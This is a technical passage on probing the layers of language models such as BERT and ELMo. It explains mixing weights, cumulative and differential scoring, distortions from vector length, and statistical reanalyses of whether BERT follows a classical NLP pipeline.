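A probe trained on one layer can use only the information readable from that layer, and the layer with the best overall score may not be best for every example. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained part-of-speech probes on each layer of BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and of multilingual BERT. All 26 probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the Dutch test words. On the remaining 1,720 words, the best layer depended on the word class. Accuracy on nouns peaked early, accuracy on verbs kept improving for more layers, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the later layers. A probe with access to several layers doesn't have to give up accuracy on one word class to gain it on another.

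Systems that use a language model's vectors also benefit from using vectors from several layers. Peters and colleagues compared ways of adding ELMo to a semantic role labelling system. Without ELMo, the system's F1 score on development data was 81.6. It rose to 84.1 with ELMo's top layer, 84.6 with a plain average of all three layers, and 84.8 with a weighted average whose weights the system learned.

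In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues used such learned weights to estimate which layers matter for each linguistic task. They also gave a probe access to one more layer at a time and measured how much its score improved.

### Mixing weights

The probe receives one vector per token, which is a weighted sum of that token's vectors at all layers:

h = γ Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ), with ℓ running from 0 to L,

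s(ℓ) = exp(a(ℓ)) / Σₖ exp(a(k)).

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, and L is the top layer. For each task, training sets a(0) to a(L) together with the probe's own weights. The second formula is a softmax, which turns these numbers into positive mixing weights that sum to one. The number γ scales the whole vector. When Peters and colleagues used only ELMo's top layer and left γ out, training failed completely on semantic role labeling.

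For BERT-large, the mixture adds only 26 parameters, one for each of the 25 layers and one for γ. It gives the probe 1,024 inputs per token, whereas concatenating all the layers would give it 25,600.

The center of gravity summarizes the weights as an average layer number:

E_s[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ).

Suppose a model has layers 0 to 4 and a probe learns the weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20. The center of gravity is 0 + 0.15 + 0.50 + 1.05 + 0.80 = 2.5.

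Very different sets of weights can have the same center. In BERT-large, a probe that puts all its weight on layer 12 has a center of 12, and so does a probe that weights all 25 layers equally. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform,

K(s) = log₂(L + 1) − H(s),

where H(s) is the entropy of the weights in bits. K is 0 for equal weights and, in BERT-large, 4.64 when a single layer has all the weight. Even with this number, the center can miss the layer with the largest weight. De Vries and colleagues point out that the two coincide only if the weights form a roughly bell-shaped curve. On most tasks, their BERTje probes put more weight on layer 0 than their multilingual BERT probes did, and such weight pulls the center below the main peak.

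### Cumulative scoring

Mixing weights come from the training data alone, so they don't show how many new examples a layer allows the probe to label correctly. Cumulative scoring measures this on evaluation data. The researcher trains a series of probes, P(0) to P(L). P(0) has access only to layer 0, P(1) to a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to P(L), which has access to every layer. Each probe learns its own mixing weights. The differential score of layer ℓ is the improvement when that layer becomes available:

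Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ − 1)).

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

E_Δ[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with ℓ running from 1 to L.

Suppose the probes for a small model have these F1 scores:

| Layers available | F1 | Differential score | Layer × differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | | |
| 0–1 | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| 0–2 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 0–3 | 91 | 1 | 3 |
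| 0–4 | 90 | −1 | −4 |
| Total | | 20 | 24 |

The expected layer is 24 / 20 = 1.2. It excludes the 70 points that the probe scores without context and the 10 points that the probe never gains. It is roughly the average layer at which the probe first gets an example right, among examples that need some context and that the probe eventually solves. This is not exact because F1 is not an average over examples.

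The last row shows a drop that should not occur in theory, since a probe with access to layers 0 to 4 could ignore layer 4. Tenney and colleagues saw such drops in the last one or two layers of BERT-large, and de Vries and colleagues saw them in the later layers of their models. Both attribute them to overfitting. If the score in the example had stayed at 91, the expected layer would have been 28 / 21, or 1.33. A drop distorts the expected layer much more when the total gain is small. Scores of 70, 72, 72, 72 and 71 give an expected layer of (2 − 4) / 1 = −2, which does not correspond to any layer. A researcher should therefore look at the whole curve before comparing expected layers.

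A cumulative score may also stay the same when a property becomes hard to read at layer 10, because the probe can still get it from layer 8. De Vries and colleagues trained both kinds of probe and found layers where the single-layer score fell while the cumulative score rose. They infer that such a layer adds some information and makes other information less accessible.

### The order of tasks in BERT

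Tenney and colleagues applied both methods to frozen copies of BERT-base and BERT-large, using eight edge-probing tasks. Six cover the properties defined in the opening section, from part of speech to coreference. The seventh, semantic proto-roles, involves predicting properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it acted deliberately. The eighth, relation classification, involves predicting how two nouns are related, for example as an object and its destination. For BERT-large, cumulative scoring takes 25 probes per task, or 200 in total.

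Before neural language models, systems for analysing text often ran as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and later programs found names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues report that BERT's layers follow a similar sequence. Under both metrics, part of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. De Vries and colleagues, using four tasks, found roughly the same order in BERTje and multilingual BERT.

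Entity types fit the sequence less well. The probe could label many entities correctly at layer 1, which gives the task a low expected layer, but the probe's score kept improving into the upper layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains come from finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organization or to a place with a government.

Semantic information was also spread across the layers much more than syntactic information. For syntax, the mixing weights tended to cluster on a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, they were close to uniform, and the cumulative score rose gradually across nearly all layers. The centers of gravity for these two tasks are therefore poor indicators of where the information is. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT has trouble representing these properties or whether semantic information is harder to localize in any model.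 *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) notes that later work has questioned whether such layer effects are real. The next section tests the order statistically.

### Why the two metrics give different layers

The metrics give the same order of tasks but point to different layers. In BERT-large, most of the improvement on many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20.

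Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can guess many labels from simple statistics about nearby words, which are available after a few layers. Hard examples may need many more layers, but they are too rare to move the expected layer much. The largest mixing weights tended to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improved the score.

The residual stream may explain why the early layers get little weight. Much of what a probe can read at layer 5 may still be readable at layer 15, along with information that the model added in between. A probe with access to all layers can then get both from layer 15 and gains little from layer 5. The expected layer is closer to the layer where the information first becomes readable, while the center of gravity is closer to the layer where most of it is readable together.

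ELMo has too few layers for such a gap. When Tenney and colleagues trained mixing weights on it, layer 1 had the largest weight on all eight tasks, consistent with the single-layer results in the previous section.

### Labels that change from layer to layer

The order of tasks is an average over many examples, and single sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues used the cumulative probes for BERT-base to track how the labels for individual sentences changed as more layers became available. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe for entity types labels "toronto" as a place when it has only the lower layers. With more layers, the probe for semantic roles identifies "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked", or defeated. The entity label then changes to organization, which is correct because the sentence is about a sports team. In this sentence,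 the entity type changes after the semantic role is identified, although entity types usually come earlier in the pipeline.

Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The probes first treat "today" as a common noun and a date. In higher layers, they treat "china today" as the name of a television network, and its semantic role changes from the time of the event to the agent.

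Tenney and colleagues picked sentences in which at least two labels were uncertain across layers, because many labels are already correct at layer 0. The examples therefore show that labels can change across layers, but not how often they do. Each label also comes from a separate probe, and both labels could change because the same new information about "smoked" became readable, so the changes don't show that BERT used the semantic role to revise the entity type.

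### Expected layers within a parse tree

The expected layer can also describe parts of a single structure. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines it with the structural probe, which recovers a parse tree from distances between vectors. For each layer ℓ of BERT, the researchers trained a structural probe on a mixture of layers 0 to ℓ. They then separately scored the links between the main verb and its direct dependents and the links inside phrases, such as the one between "the" and "concert" in "The concert caused a major stir."

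The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb, which suggests that the tree becomes readable from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the two groups had similar expected layers. Distance may explain part of the difference in BERT, since links to the main verb tend to span more words, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that longer spans raise the expected layer. The tree score usually falls in the last layers for structural probes, but here the overall score did not, because the cumulative mixture still included the middle layers.

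The researchers also compared sentences where BERT preferred the correct verb form with sentences where it preferred the wrong one. When the model failed, links to the main verb had a lower expected layer in BERT-base and a higher one in BERT-large. The paper proposes that there is an optimal range of layers for forming these links. The evidence for this is thin, because BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, and the expected layer shifted in opposite directions in the two models.

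### How vector length distorts mixing weights

Mixing weights have a fault that has nothing to do with language. What a layer contributes to the mixture depends on the length of its vectors as well as on its weight. Suppose layer 0 has vectors of length 1, layer 1 has vectors of length 10, and the probe works best when both contribute equally. The weights must then satisfy

s(0) · 1 = s(1) · 10,

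so s(0) is 0.91 and s(1) is 0.09. The center of gravity is 0.09, although the two layers are equally useful. If the vectors had the same length, it would be 0.5.

In a coreference task, an earlier study found large mixing weights on layer 0 of XLNet, a model related to BERT that learns to predict the tokens of a text in varying orders. The study concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the large weights could instead make up for short vectors. Its pilot experiment measured the average vector length at each layer of XLNet and BERT, using 500 tokens per run and averaging over three runs. XLNet's layer 0 vectors were far shorter than those of its other layers, while BERT's vectors had similar lengths throughout.

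Separate probes support this explanation. Fayyaz and colleagues trained a dependency probe on each layer of XLNet, and compression was only 5.0 at layer 0, compared with 14.1 at the best layer. Layer 0 is therefore a poor source of at least dependency information.

They fix this by normalizing each layer's vectors before mixing them, so that all layers have a similar scale. Peters and colleagues had already noted that normalizing ELMo's layers sometimes helped, because the distribution of values differs between layers.

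The problem is also relevant to current models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that vectors in transformers often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured smaller but still substantial growth over the layers it analysed, by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. When lower layers have shorter vectors, a probe must give them larger weights to use them equally, which lowers the center of gravity.

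Comparing tasks on one model is safer than comparing models. BERT's vectors have the same lengths whether the probe predicts parts of speech or coreference, so length alone cannot easily explain why one task has a higher center than another. It also cannot easily explain the effect of annotation schemes that Kuznetsov and Gurevych found, since they changed only the labels.

### What normalized weights can show

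Normalizing removes the effect of length, but the weights may still fail to identify the best layers. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) tested this on the speech models wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. The researchers normalized every layer, learned mixing weights for several tasks, and evaluated every second layer on its own. They compared the ranking of layers by weight with the ranking by score using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

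| Task | Rank correlation between weight and score |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement | 0.71 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.39 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |

For voice conversion, layers with larger weights tended to do worse on their own. The paper concludes that the weights are not informative and recommends testing layers separately. But some disagreement between weights and single-layer scores is expected, because the weights describe how layers work in combination. If two neighbouring layers contain the same information, a probe can put nearly all the weight on one of them, even though both would score well alone.

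Researchers still use mixing weights to judge which layers matter. *HydraQE* (2026), a system that rates the quality of speech translations, puts most of the weight on layers 16 to 24 of its underlying model. The paper takes this as a sign that the system relies more on meaning than on the output layers, which were trained to transcribe speech.

A stronger test is to remove layers from the mixture and measure how the probe's performance changes. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained linear probes on weighted mixtures of all layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to predict whether the model had answered a question correctly. The mixing weights varied more between random seeds than between training languages, so they should not be interpreted from a single run. The researchers then set the weights of three neighbouring layers at a time to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing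 middle layers reduced the probe's performance most, and removing layers with larger weights tended to have a larger effect.

But a probe with fixed, equal weights performed about as well. Neighbouring layers are similar, so a plain average preserves much of what the middle layers contain, and the rest of the probe can learn to extract it. Removing layers from this equal-weight probe caused losses in nearly the same places. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the middle layers matter because of the model's vectors, not because of the learned weights. The removal experiment supports this conclusion, which could not have been drawn from the weights alone.

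Another option is to drop mixing weights and average the layer numbers by the score of a separate probe on each layer. Fayyaz and colleagues do this with compression, c(ℓ), to compare BERT with other models:

E_c[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ).

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses accuracy in the same formula and divides the result by the number of the top layer, so that models of different depths share a scale from 0 to 1. Vector length no longer affects the weighting, but the average tends to stay near the middle because even poor layers have fairly high scores. If the five F1 scores in the worked example came from separate layers, the average before division would be 898 / 426, or 2.1, compared with 2.0 for five equal scores.

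### Gains over the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, do not mix layers. They argue that if a model works like a pipeline, a task belongs where the model adds the relevant information rather than where the most information is available. For example, in a pipeline of separate programs, part-of-speech tagging belongs at the tagger, even though every later program can still read the tags.

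They therefore compare each layer with the one just below it. Their measures build on conditional probing, which joins a layer to layer 0 so that the layer gets credit only for new information. With Acc for a probe's accuracy and [ℓ; k] for the vectors of layers ℓ and k joined end to end, the four measures are:

| | Compared with layer 0 | Compared with the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | Acc(ℓ) − Acc(0) | Acc(ℓ) − Acc(ℓ − 1) |
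| Conditional | Acc([ℓ; 0]) − Acc(0) | Acc([ℓ; ℓ − 1]) − Acc(ℓ − 1) |

To compare tasks with different overall accuracy, they convert the conditional gains over the previous layer into shares of the total. Negative gains count as zero:

G(ℓ) = max(0, Acc([ℓ; ℓ − 1]) − Acc(ℓ − 1)),

EMI(ℓ) = G(ℓ) / Σₖ G(k).

EMI stands for emergent information. Suppose layers 0, 1 and 2 have accuracies of 80%, 90% and 88%, and joining layer 1 with either layer 0 or layer 2 gives 91%. Subtracting layer 1's accuracy from layer 2's gives layer 2 a gain of −2 points. The conditional gain is the joined pair's accuracy minus the earlier layer's accuracy. It is 11 points for layer 1 and 1 point for layer 2, so their shares of the total gain are 92% and 8%. Layer 2 has lost some information but also added a little.

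Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on one language. They chose two pairs of tasks in which one task should need deeper processing than the other. In the first pair, the probe predicts the part of speech of words that have their most frequent tag or of words that do not. In the second, it predicts the position of a word's head (the parent) or of that head's head (the grandparent). The table gives the layer with the highest value, averaged over the seven models.

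| Measure | Most frequent tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over layer 0, subtracted | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Gain over layer 0, conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Gain over previous layer, subtracted | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gain over previous layer, conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The layers that improve most on layer 0 are mostly in the middle of the model. The largest gains over the previous layer come earlier, with layers 1 to 3 accounting for 61% to 77% of the total gain, depending on the task. This agrees with the early differential scores in BERT-large, although the two studies used different probes and tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the most useful features are fairly shallow, since layer 1 is the first with access to context.

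The expected order holds for only one of the pairs, parents and grandparents. Layers 1 to 3 provide 67% of the gain for parents and 61% for grandparents, so information about grandparents emerges slightly later. For parts of speech, the order depends on the measure. Words with an unusual tag have a later peak when each layer is compared with layer 0, but an earlier one when it is compared with the previous layer. A probe already does well on the most frequent tags at layer 0, so the gains for those tags are small and their shares less reliable. Counting negative gains as zero makes the shares even less reliable, because it keeps random increases and discards random decreases.

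The results also vary widely between models. For words with an unusual tag, layer 1 provides 55% of the gain in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. The models differ in training data as well as language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute the variation to the languages.

Comparing only neighbouring layers can also make old information look new. If a property is readable at layer 4, hard to read at layer 5 and readable again at layer 6, the comparison counts it as new information at layer 6. Cumulative scoring avoids this error because a probe with access to layers 0 to 6 can already use layer 4.

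## Testing whether the order of tasks across layers is real

The claim that BERT handles surface features first, then syntax, then semantics rests largely on Jawahar et al. (2019) and Tenney et al. (2019). Both studies inferred the order by inspecting their scores. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) ran statistical tests on both sets of results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the evidence for this order is inconclusive.

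### Best layers on the SentEval tasks

Niu and colleagues started from the best layers that Jawahar and colleagues had found for the ten SentEval tasks. They numbered the surface, syntactic and semantic groups 1 to 3 and compared them with the best layers using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that counts pairs. A pair of tasks from different groups agrees with the pipeline if the task from the later group has the higher best layer, and disagrees if it has the lower one. With C pairs that agree and D that disagree,

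τ = (C − D) / √(PQ),

where P is the number of pairs from different groups and Q is the number of pairs with different best layers. When agreements and disagreements balance, τ is 0.

| Tasks | Agree | Disagree | Same layer | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 24 | 3 | 4 | 0.596 |
| Syntactic and semantic only | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.269 |

Most of the overall correlation comes from the two surface tasks, which have the two lowest best layers. Chance alone would produce that result in 1 of 45 cases. The order of syntax and semantics is much less certain. Of the 56 ways to label three of the other eight tasks as syntactic and five as semantic, 20 give a τ of at least 0.269.

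Niu and colleagues also assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest product of accuracies. This lowered τ to 0.455 for all ten tasks and to 0.049 for syntax and semantics, where eight pairs agreed and seven disagreed.

Small differences in accuracy can change these figures a lot. For the tense of the main verb, accuracy stays between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11 and peaks at layer 9. If the peak had been at layer 6, τ for syntax and semantics would have been 0.054, and if it had been at layer 11, τ would have been 0.310. Accuracy at layer 6 is only 0.2 points lower than at layer 9, a difference of about 20 of the 10,000 test sentences.

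The grouping of the tasks matters even more. SentEval classes tense, subject number and object number as semantic, but Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that they are arguably syntactic or morphological. With these three in the syntactic group, ten pairs agree, two tie and none disagree, so τ rises to 0.60. The reanalysis therefore does not rule out an order. But this grouping leaves only two semantic tasks, and 3 of the 28 possible choices of two tasks would do equally well, so eight tasks are too few to settle the question.

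### Gains spread evenly across layers

Using Tenney and colleagues' results on BERT-large, Niu and colleagues correlated three measures with the positions of the eight tasks in the pipeline. They used Pearson's r, which measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line.

| Measure | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Center of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
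| Concentration of gains in a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer, which weights layer numbers by the gain each layer brings, follows the pipeline order closely, but the center of gravity, which uses the probe's mixing weights instead, does not. One likely reason is that the mixing weights are nearly uniform for the last two tasks, proto-roles and relations, which pulls their centers of gravity toward layer 12.

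The last row of the table casts doubt on the first. It measures how far a task's gains are from an even spread, and it follows the pipeline almost as closely as the expected layer does. An invented model with four layers shows why the two are hard to separate:

| Task | Gains at layers 1 to 4 | Expected layer | Concentration, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
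| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

Task B has a higher expected layer than task A, but all four layers contribute equally to B, so its expected layer of 2.5 is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Task C has the same expected layer, although all its gains come from layers 2 and 3.

The results for BERT-large resemble the comparison of A and B. All eight tasks gain most in one of the first four layers, six of them in layer 1. The later tasks have higher expected layers because their scores keep improving over more layers, not because their largest gains come later. This difference between the tasks is real, but it does not show that BERT finishes processing syntax before it starts processing semantics. Niu and colleagues argue that the results are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being distributed in parallel through the layers, with the semantic information spread more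 evenly. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) offers some support for this view, since it found that the neurons most useful for each of its tasks were spread across all of BERT's layers, whereas in the other models they came from fewer layers.

Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give only an order. Layer 8 comes after layer 4, but it need not be twice as far through any process. They instead ranked the 24 layers by gain for each task and correlated the ranking with depth. The correlation was positive for every task, meaning that gains tended to be larger in lower layers, and ranged from 0.659 for part of speech to 0.261 for relations. The correlations also followed the pipeline order, tending to be lower for later tasks (r = −0.793, p = 0.02).

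Pearson's r treats the eight pipeline positions as evenly spaced, an assumption Niu and colleagues reject for layers. Kendall's τ does not make this assumption and gives −0.64, with 23 of the 28 pairs of tasks in the expected order. The probability of a result at least this strong in either direction by chance is about 0.03. The tasks therefore still tend to follow the pipeline order under a rank test, but the cause is uncertain. Niu and colleagues found that harder tasks also had more evenly spread gains (r = −0.879), so difficulty could produce the same pattern as linguistic level.

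### The GridLoc probe

Tenney and colleagues learned one set of mixing weights per task and applied it to every sentence. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc, whose weights can change from sentence to sentence and cover token positions as well as layers. It works as follows:

1. BERT-base produces a vector for every token at every layer.
2. Within each layer ℓ, a recurrent network reads the token vectors and assigns each token t a weight a(t, ℓ). The weights in a layer sum to one.
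3. The weighted sum of the token vectors h(t, ℓ) gives one vector for the layer, v(ℓ) = Σₜ a(t, ℓ) h(t, ℓ).
4. A second attention step assigns each layer a weight b(ℓ), based on v(ℓ). These weights also sum to one.
5. An MLP predicts the label from the combined vector, Σ b(ℓ) v(ℓ), with the sum running over the layers.

The researchers trained GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 probe epochs. They took the layer with the most weight in each record and obtained a τ of 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic tasks alone.

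They consider this result more robust because it draws on 600 records per task. But the 30 records from each run are successive states of the same probe, so they are not independent. The number of tasks has not changed either, and that number still limits any conclusion about syntactic and semantic tasks in general.

#### Variation across sentences and seeds

The layer with the most weight often differed from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation across test sentences was at least one layer for six of the ten tasks. The values ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. The high value for tense fits the flat accuracy curve that Jawahar and colleagues found, since the choice of layer makes little difference if many work equally well.

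The results also depended on the random seed. For swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with seed 0 and 0.78 with seed 1. A noticeable group of sentences had the most weight at layer 12 with seed 0, but not with seed 1. The weights also changed during training. In one run on the replaced-word task, they settled only after about 15 epochs, so stopping earlier would have given a different distribution.

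#### Stable token positions

The token weights were much steadier. For most sentences, GridLoc put the most weight on the same token in every layer, and that token usually made linguistic sense. For tense, it was the verb or a piece of it, such as "-ed". For swapped clauses, it was the conjunction between them, and for word content, it was the word in question.

Mohebbi and colleagues had found many of the same tokens using gradients instead of attention, so these patterns are less likely to come from GridLoc's design. The two methods give different results for sentence length, where GridLoc favoured the start marker and the gradient method highlighted the full stop and final separator in higher layers.

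Tree depth was the exception, because GridLoc gave the most weight to different tokens at different layers, in a pattern related to part of speech. On average, the weight on prepositions peaked at layer 3.19, on verbs at 5.03 and on nouns at 7.33. Niu and colleagues see this as evidence against a pipeline, because parts of speech belong to the same linguistic level but their weights peak at different layers. They also take it as evidence that BERT represents parts of speech, since the probe's training labels gave only tree depth.

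The second conclusion is stronger than the first. The token weights sum to one even in a layer that the probe barely uses, so a clear pattern in that layer may have little effect on the prediction. Part of speech is also related to a token's position in the sentence. Punctuation, for example, often comes at the end, so some of the differences may reflect position.

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are a disputed measure of importance. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the probe's errors, so they can overfit along with the rest of the probe, although Niu and colleagues argue that attention avoids overfitting because it is not the target of training. GridLoc is therefore better evidence that the preferred layer is unstable than of where BERT stores a property.

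### How much of the pipeline claim remains

Tenney and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They called their work exploratory, reported that semantic information was spread across the network, and showed that the order for a single sentence can differ from the average. The reanalysis mainly weakens the stronger interpretation that each linguistic level has its own region of the model.

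*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the pipeline order, syntax followed by semantics, as the emerging consensus for large language models, and partly confirms that order with geometric methods.

Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, has since reported evidence for early syntax and late semantics without using a probe. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for tokens whose direction predicts the length of the other token vectors in the same layer. They call a token repelling if vectors pointing in a similar direction tend to be short, and attracting if those vectors tend to be long. In the early layers of five models, including BERT and Llama 3.2, the repelling tokens were mostly function words such as "the".

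They then replaced strong repelling tokens at layer 1 of a fine-tuned BERT with zeros. Part-of-speech accuracy fell to 6.8%, compared with 74.0% when they removed the same number of random tokens. At layer 12, removing strong attracting tokens lowered sentiment accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 90.4% for random tokens, while part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 90.2%.

The removal experiments compare only one syntactic task with one semantic task. A removal at layer 1 also affects every later layer, so the result does not show that BERT works out parts of speech at layer 1.

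### Designing a sound test

Before probing, a researcher should write down the expected order, including which group each task belongs to, and decide how to summarize each task's curve. The SentEval results show that moving three tasks between groups can change the conclusion. One summary that uses only the order of the layers is the median, the lowest layer by which a cumulative probe has made half its total gain. For the invented tasks A, B and C, the medians are layers 1, 2 and 2. The researcher can show the spread by also reporting the layers at which the probe reaches a quarter and three quarters of its gain. These are layers 1 and 2 for A, 1 and 3 for B, and 2 and 3 for C.

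The next step is to make the tasks comparable in difficulty. Kunz and Kuhlmann's parent and grandparent tasks have the same format, but grandparents are harder to predict, so this is only a partial control. A stricter control is to compare examples from each task whose correct labels get similar probabilities from a layer-0 probe.

Context length needs its own control. Slobodkin and colleagues compare two tasks as if both had the same distribution of lengths:

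NDE = Σ_c [E₂(c) − E₁(c)] · P₁(c).

NDE stands for natural direct effect. E₁(c) and E₂(c) are the expected layers of the two tasks for examples in length range c, and P₁(c) is the share of the first task's examples in that range. This adjustment changed the gap for one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as large, and reversed the order of some other pairs. The result depends on which task's length distribution the researcher applies to both tasks, so it is worth calculating it with each.

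Each probe then needs to be run with several random seeds, with one result per seed. Three seeds are rarely enough. If two layers are equally good, the same layer will still score higher on all three seeds a quarter of the time, so *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) treats results from three seeds only as evidence of direction. With six seeds, the chance that they all agree falls to about 3%.

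The number of seeds needed also depends on the model. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), the accuracy of a syntax probe on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B ranged from 0.479 to 0.625 over three seeds, while an instruction-tuned Llama model scored 0.625 every time. *Probing with Noise* (2022) is stricter, retraining each probe 50 times and giving 99% confidence intervals for the average scores. These seeds vary only the probe, so they don't capture the variation that comes from pretraining the language model with a different seed.

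Two layers can differ reliably even if the intervals around their scores overlap, so the researcher should calculate an interval for the difference itself. With n seeds, an average difference d and a standard deviation s of the differences, the 95% interval is

d ± t · s / √n,

where t is about 2.09 for 20 seeds. If layer 8 beats layer 6 by an average of 0.2 points and s is 0.5, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43. The researcher should then avoid naming layer 8 as the best layer.

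This interval covers the probe's randomness but not the choice of test sentences. To include both, the researcher can resample seeds and test sentences with replacement perhaps 1,000 times, each time using the same sentences for every layer of a task. Each repetition gives a new median layer for every task and a new τ for the whole order. The range of these values shows how stable the order is for the chosen tasks. Resampling can also compare probes for different tasks, whereas the McNemar test that Zhu and colleagues use requires both probes to label the same examples.

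Finally, the researcher can shuffle the group labels among the tasks to see how often chance produces an equally strong order. This shows whether there are enough tasks. With three syntactic and three semantic tasks, a perfect separation in the predicted direction would occur by chance 1 time in 20, and with five of each, 1 time in 252. Closely related tasks, such as subject number and object number, add less evidence than these figures suggest.

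## How the layer pattern differs between models

Most of the results so far come from ELMo and BERT, and researchers have probed few other models as widely. *Holmes*, a benchmark of linguistic competence, reviews more than 270 probing studies covering over 200 tasks and 150 language models. Researchers had probed only three of the models on more than 20% of the tasks, and part of speech was the only task they had tested on more than 20% of the models.

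Comparing models also raises problems that do not arise within one model, because two models can differ in number of layers, vector size, tokenizer, training objective and training text, often all at once.

### Depth, width and scale

The usual way to compare models with different numbers of layers is to use relative depth,

r = ℓ / L,

where ℓ is the layer number and L is the total number of layers. For example, the best layers for dependencies in the work of Liu and colleagues, 8 in BERT-base and 16 to 17 in BERT-large, have relative depths of 0.67 and 0.67 to 0.71.

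Relative depth is less precise in shallow models. *Where meaning lives* (2026) probes ten models for psycholinguistic features. The deepest model, Qwen3-32B, has 64 layers, so each layer covers 0.016 of the relative scale, while each layer of BERT-base covers 0.083. A difference of 0.05 between the two models' best depths is therefore less than one layer of BERT-base.

The scale also assumes that deeper models spread the same processing across all their layers. If a property became readable after four layers in every model, its relative depth would be 0.33 in a 12-layer model and 0.06 in a 64-layer one, even though the process was the same. Researchers should therefore report the layer number as well.

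Differences in width are harder to deal with, because a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers has more than five times as many weights as one on vectors of 768. Li and Subramani trained the same linear probe on all their models to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Their layer-0 results suggest how much the difference in probe size matters. Control accuracy here is inflection accuracy minus selectivity.

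| Model | Vector size | Inflection, layer 0 | Control task, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 93.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 92.9% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 93.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 94.2% | 92.5% |

Accuracy on inflection is almost the same throughout the table, but the probes on the widest vectors are far better at memorizing arbitrary labels. Width is not the only cause, since OLMo 2 7B also has vectors of 4,096 numbers and its control accuracy is 76.9%. Tokenizers also differ, so a word that is whole in one model may be split in another.

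A researcher can reduce the problem by projecting all vectors to the same number of dimensions before passing them to the probe. Fayyaz and colleagues use 256 dimensions. If the projection is trained as part of the probe, as theirs is, it still has more weights for wider vectors, so control accuracy is also worth reporting.

The scale of the vectors also varies between models. Training a separate probe on each layer avoids the distortion that vector length causes in mixing weights. Li and Subramani found that models also differ in how many directions are needed to account for a given share of the variation among a layer's vectors. In BERT, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, this number changed gradually with depth. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variation. Such directions would dominate a method based on clusters or distances,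 but a linear probe can give them little weight. At the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe still predicted inflection with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

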